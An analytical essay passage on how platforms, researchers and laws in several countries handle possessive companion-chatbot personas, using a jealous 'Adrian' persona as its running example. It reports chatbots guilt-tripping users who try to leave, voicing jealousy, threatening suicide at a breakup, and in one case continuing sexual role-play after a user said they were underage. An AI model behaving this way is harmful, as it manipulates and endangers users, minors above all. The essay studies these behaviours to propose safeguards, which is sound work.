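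Platforms also have written rules. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, summarises Character.AI's community guidelines as it captured them in May 2026. They prohibit harassment, real-world violence, extremism and illegal sexual content, among other things. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content*, the company still allows fictional storytelling in violent genres. Neither summary mentions characters who control the user. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, a British report on chatbots and violence against women, looked for a public Character.AI document on the model's own part in abusive role play and found none. (If the company's sale goes through, the new owner could rewrite all of this.)

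JanitorAI's *Violence*, last updated in June 2026, is much more explicit. It allows coercive control, manipulation and financial abuse in fiction if the creator labels them and doesn't glorify them. "Glorify" is hard to apply to dark romance, where the hero's possessiveness is supposed to be attractive. Moderators who took the rule literally would have to remove much of the genre, but they would remove almost nothing if they accepted "it's only a story" as a defense.

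AI Dungeon deals with the same problem by rating scenarios. In AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines*, the rating depends on how the story presents the control as well as on how severe it is:

| What the scenario contains | Rating |
|---|---|
| Mild jealousy, without much detail | Teen (13 and over) |
| One partner gaslighting the other, shown as wrong | Mature (17 and over) |
| A large gap in authority that the story treats as an ethical problem | Mature (17 and over) |
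| Manipulation, coercion or control presented as romantic | Unrated (18 and over) |

Adrian is hard to rate. His jealousy is mild enough for Teen, but he employs the user and pays her rent, and his text doesn't treat this as a problem, so a strict moderator might well choose Unrated.

The creator sets the rating, though moderators can overrule it. The rating describes the published text and doesn't limit what the AI can generate, so a Teen-rated Adrian could behave like an Unrated one by the tenth message. AI Dungeon has separate safety settings for the output. Private and unlisted scenarios are exempt from the guidelines, but the company still blocks content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children.

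### When the site lists it

Kieserman and colleagues suggest two tools for people who want to avoid characters like Adrian. One is a setting that hides characters clearly meant for intimacy. The other is a system of specific tags, including trigger warnings, like the one on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own.

The setting would be simple to use, but it would hide many kind boyfriend personas along with the controlling ones, because most popular personas are intimate but few are possessive. It would also miss some intimate characters. The researchers put 32% of popular personas in a general category and suspected that creators had meant some of these for intimate role-play too.

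Tags can be more precise. On Archive of Our Own, "Dead Dove: Do Not Eat" means that a story contains exactly what its other tags list, as a student explains in USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Dead Dove*. JanitorAI has borrowed the phrase, and its *Dead Dove and Content Warnings* requires the tag, plus a specific warning, for domestic violence, psychological or emotional abuse, slavery, organised crime and many other themes. Users can block keywords to avoid seeing such characters. If a creator leaves the tags off, moderators add them, and they remove the character only if the misuse is repeated or malicious.

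Jealousy and possessiveness aren't on JanitorAI's list. A devoted mafia husband who never raises his voice needs the tag because he is in the mafia, but Adrian needs it only if a moderator decides that he is emotionally abusive, and his short text gives the moderator little evidence. JanitorAI also requires warnings only for themes the creator has written into the bot, so a gentle character who turns controlling without being asked to would have no warning.

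Bridgland, Jones and Bellet's 2023 meta-analysis of experiments on trigger warnings found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand but didn't make the material less upsetting. Warnings also didn't reliably lead people to avoid the material, and sometimes attracted them to it. Kieserman and colleagues point out that users may also overlook warnings. Blocking a keyword doesn't depend on how a user reacts to a warning, because she decides once and then never sees the characters tagged with it. It works only if the tags are accurate.

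Other services mostly filter for sex or for maturity in general. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that Talkie has "not safe for work" filters in its chatbot search. Storychat limits dark and intense themes to adults who turn off a content filter, according to its *User Guide*. An adult can't use a single switch to allow dark stories but exclude possessive men.

Platforms could also have people read each persona before promoting it on the homepage. Nobody can read every persona on a site, so the rest would appear only when users search for them.

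### While the chatbot replies

The model writes its replies during the chat, so nobody can review them in advance, as a moderator could with a story. Kieserman and colleagues therefore think platforms will probably have to audit what their chatbots produce.

The usual safeguard is a filter that checks each message. McGlynn and colleagues explain that this works badly for abuse that builds up gradually, because each message can fall below the filter's threshold while the conversation as a whole is clearly harmful. "Who were you with?" is an ordinary question, and only a system that looks across several weeks of chats could detect that Adrian asks it every night. Fiction is also hard to filter because the same line can be good drama in one chat and frightening in another.

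The categories that companies filter for also omit controlling behaviour. Replika sorts messages into safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm. McGlynn and colleagues note that none of these is designed to detect a user who is uncomfortable or has withdrawn consent. Replika also reports that its safety training worked reasonably well in short contexts, but makes no such claim for long ones. CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services* lists sexually explicit content, self-harm and the sexualisation of minors as material its systems should refuse, so Adrian could interrogate the user for an hour without producing anything on the list.

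The most direct guidance on possessive behaviour comes from research on teenagers. In September 2026, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots. A language model had judged from the text that teenagers probably wrote the posts. (In a check of 1,000 posts, it was right about 95% of the time when it applied that label, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts.)

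One user described a character that seemed upset whenever the user mentioned being away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". The researchers recommend that a companion should not express jealousy, abandonment, neediness or distress when a user disengages. The companion can have a stable personality, but it should never make the user feel obliged to stay.

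To enforce this, Namvarpour and colleagues propose a "companion harness", a layer of software around the model. It would hold the persona, the user's chosen role and a set of boundaries, and check each reply against them before the user saw it. If Adrian's next line were "You can't go", the harness could catch it and have the model write another. Many of the parts exist, but the researchers haven't tested the whole system. They suggest comparing the same companion with and without the harness.

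Their guidance leaves open how to treat a jealous character that an adult has chosen. If no companion may ever express jealousy, Adrian can't be played as written. A narrower rule would let him be jealous of a colleague in the story, but not of the user's real friends or her bedtime. The harness would then have to tell jealousy within the story from jealousy about the user's real life, which is often difficult even for a human reader. When it can't tell, it could have the model ask whether she is still playing. That would spoil some scenes, but a user who says yes can carry on.

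### When the user wants to leave

A chatbot's reply to a goodbye is easier to regulate than its personality, because the reply comes at a single moment and a company can test it. In tests by De Freitas and colleagues, the wellness app Flourish never responded manipulatively, which McGlynn and colleagues take as proof that such replies are a design choice. The result shows that a company can build a companion that lets users leave without manipulating them. But Flourish's companion isn't written as a possessive boyfriend, so the result doesn't show that a persona like Adrian would do the same without extra safeguards.

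Namvarpour and colleagues want software to flag farewells that use guilt, fear of missing out or claims that the character will suffer. They also want users to be able to pause a relationship, reset it, delete the character's memories or take the history elsewhere. These measures would remove some of the relationship-based deceptive patterns that Chen and Hiniker describe, without anyone having to decide whether a persona is abusive.

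A simpler measure would be to let users leave without involving the character. The app could have a button that ends the session without sending the model a message, so Adrian could not send a clingy reply. It could also send notifications in the company's name instead of the character's. The woman visiting her boyfriend would then have received a plain reminder that she had an unread message, instead of her companion asking why she was with somebody else.

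### Who may use the chatbot

Character.AI has barred minors from open-ended chat since November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it was going further than its peers to protect minors while still offering them ways to "discover, play, and create". One of these is Stories, guided narratives in which users' decisions affect the plot. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, describes Stories as designed for all users, but especially teenagers. A 15-year-old could therefore still encounter a possessive character in a story, but couldn't spend months in open-ended chat with that character.

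Only this measure fully deals with a possessive persona, and only for users the company correctly identifies as minors. CHAI, for example, estimates age from a selfie or checks a government ID. For an adult user of Adrian, the only change is having to prove her age.

Some posters in Namvarpour and colleagues' data objected to such bans, arguing that many teenagers use the apps for comfort and creativity rather than sex. One had relied on an app to manage their mental health until it shut them out. Another left a platform to avoid face verification. Several supported protection but wanted specific limits, with time to adjust, instead of a complete ban.

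The same data contain the best argument for a ban. During role-play, one user said they were underage, and the character continued with sexual language and unwanted touching. Specific limits won't work if a model can't reliably change its behaviour when a child states their age.

### Who is responsible for what Adrian says

If Adrian forbids the user to see a colleague she had dinner with, three parties each wrote part of the exchange. The creator wrote "Jealous", the user wrote about the dinner, and the model wrote the order not to see the colleague.

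Kieserman and colleagues found that Reddit users disagreed about whom to blame in such cases. Some blamed the platform, while others blamed the creator or the person chatting. Some suspected other users, believing that bots learn from everybody's conversations. Earlier research that they cite suggests that whom people blame depends on the setting. When a customer service bot fails, people tend to blame the company that uses it. When users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting abuse in 2016, some of the public blamed the users or the bot itself. Replika users tend to blame the developers.

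Companies' terms often shift responsibility to others. Cantina's *Community Guidelines and Policies* makes creators responsible for a bot's name, description, avatar and prompts. McGlynn and colleagues found that Character.AI and xAI hold users responsible, which treats a harmful reply as the user's misuse even when the model could have refused.

It seems fairer to judge each of them by what they could have done about the threat. The creator could have left out "Jealous", but doesn't control the model and can't read the chat. The user could have edited the reply or closed the app, but only after seeing the threat. The company chose the model, trained or tuned it, decides what to filter and can test it in advance, so it should bear most of the responsibility for replies. The creator is more responsible when the abuse is already in the greeting, as with the man who slaps the user before she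 types anything. A user has little reason to complain about a threat she instructed Adrian to make.

This division also matters legally. Laws that protect social media companies from liability assume that the company only hosts what other people wrote. Kieserman et al. and McGlynn et al. both point out that a chatbot service generates the risky content itself. Persona text is closer to an ordinary post, because a user wrote it and the platform published it.

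### Whether the main laws would reach him

Recent laws on companion chatbots mostly concern children, suicide and whether users know they are talking to a machine. The table shows whether each law would apply to a possessive persona that an adult uses.

| Law or rules | Main requirements | Would it reach Adrian? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; a protocol on suicide and self-harm; extra protection for known minors | Not for jealousy |
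| New York's companion law (in force since November 2025) | A reminder at the start and every three hours that the companion isn't human; a protocol on suicide and self-harm | No, but it would interrupt him |
| China's rules on human-like AI (draft of December 2025) | No emotional manipulation that harms mental health; no obstruction when users leave; a reminder after two hours | Possibly, if he manipulates her or won't let her go |
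| Australia's codes on age-restricted material (applied to companion chatbots since March 2026) | Age checks for chatbots that can produce sexual, self-harm or similar content | No, once she has proved her age |

California's law could still affect one controlling tactic. It requires companies to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicidal content, and the character in Chen and Hiniker's study threatened to kill himself when his girlfriend wanted to break up. A filter built to comply with the law might block that threat because it mentions suicide, not because it is controlling.

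New York's reminder probably won't help Adrian's user much, who already knows Adrian isn't real. In Namvarpour and colleagues' data, knowing that a companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation.

China's draft comes closest because it covers both manipulation and leaving, for users of any age. The final wording may differ. Even under the draft, a regulator would probably need evidence that Adrian's replies had harmed someone, not just the word "Jealous" in his description.

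McGlynn and colleagues explain why Britain's criminal offence of controlling or coercive behaviour doesn't cover a controlling chatbot persona. The offence requires repeated controlling behaviour with a serious effect on the victim, which a chatbot's behaviour could match. But the two parties must also be "personally connected", for example by marriage or an intimate personal relationship, and a court is unlikely to apply that to a user and a chatbot. A chatbot also can't have a guilty mind, and prosecutors can generally convict a company only if a sufficiently senior person in it committed the crime.

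A civil claim might have a better chance. The Court of Appeal found that British Gas could be liable for harassment after its computer system apparently sent a former customer a series of threatening letters in error. McGlynn and colleagues see this as a possible precedent for automated output. Unwanted notifications would be a closer match to the letters than Adrian's messages are, because the customer hadn't asked for the letters, whereas Adrian's user opened the app and chose him.

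Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, so it may apply to published personas but not to every private companion. Its duties to protect adults concern illegal content, and it is legal to publish a persona that plays a jealous boss. McGlynn and colleagues want Parliament to extend the act to all chatbots and to make dangerous deployment an offence. A company would commit this offence if it released a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm, such as serious psychological harm to users. To prosecute Adrian's platform, prosecutors would need evidence of harm that researchers haven't yet produced.

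### The objection that users will go elsewhere

Restrictions could drive users to services with fewer rules. Kieserman and colleagues raise this possibility because many Reddit users already complained about Character.AI's filters, and some exchanged ways to get around them. The researchers don't measure how many people have left. After losing access to a platform, one user in Namvarpour and colleagues' data built their own version with an AI coding tool because they couldn't bear to wait for access to return.

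If Character.AI banned possessive characters, some of their fans would probably move to a site like Chub AI, where they would have less protection. McGlynn and colleagues report that Chub AI, another role-play service, suggests "domestic abuse" as a standard category.

This is a good argument against banning the characters, but a service with looser content rules isn't always worse in every respect. JanitorAI permits coercive control in fiction but requires a label for it, which Character.AI's guidelines don't appear to do. Users who are attached to a particular character also lose something by moving. One user said they could recreate theirs on another service, but it wouldn't feel like the same companion.

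The objection is much weaker against rules about labels, notifications and goodbyes, which leave the character available to users who want him. Someone who enjoys a jealous boss like Adrian has little reason to change services because he lets her end a chat without protest. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, clingy and coercive farewells made people think worse of the app.
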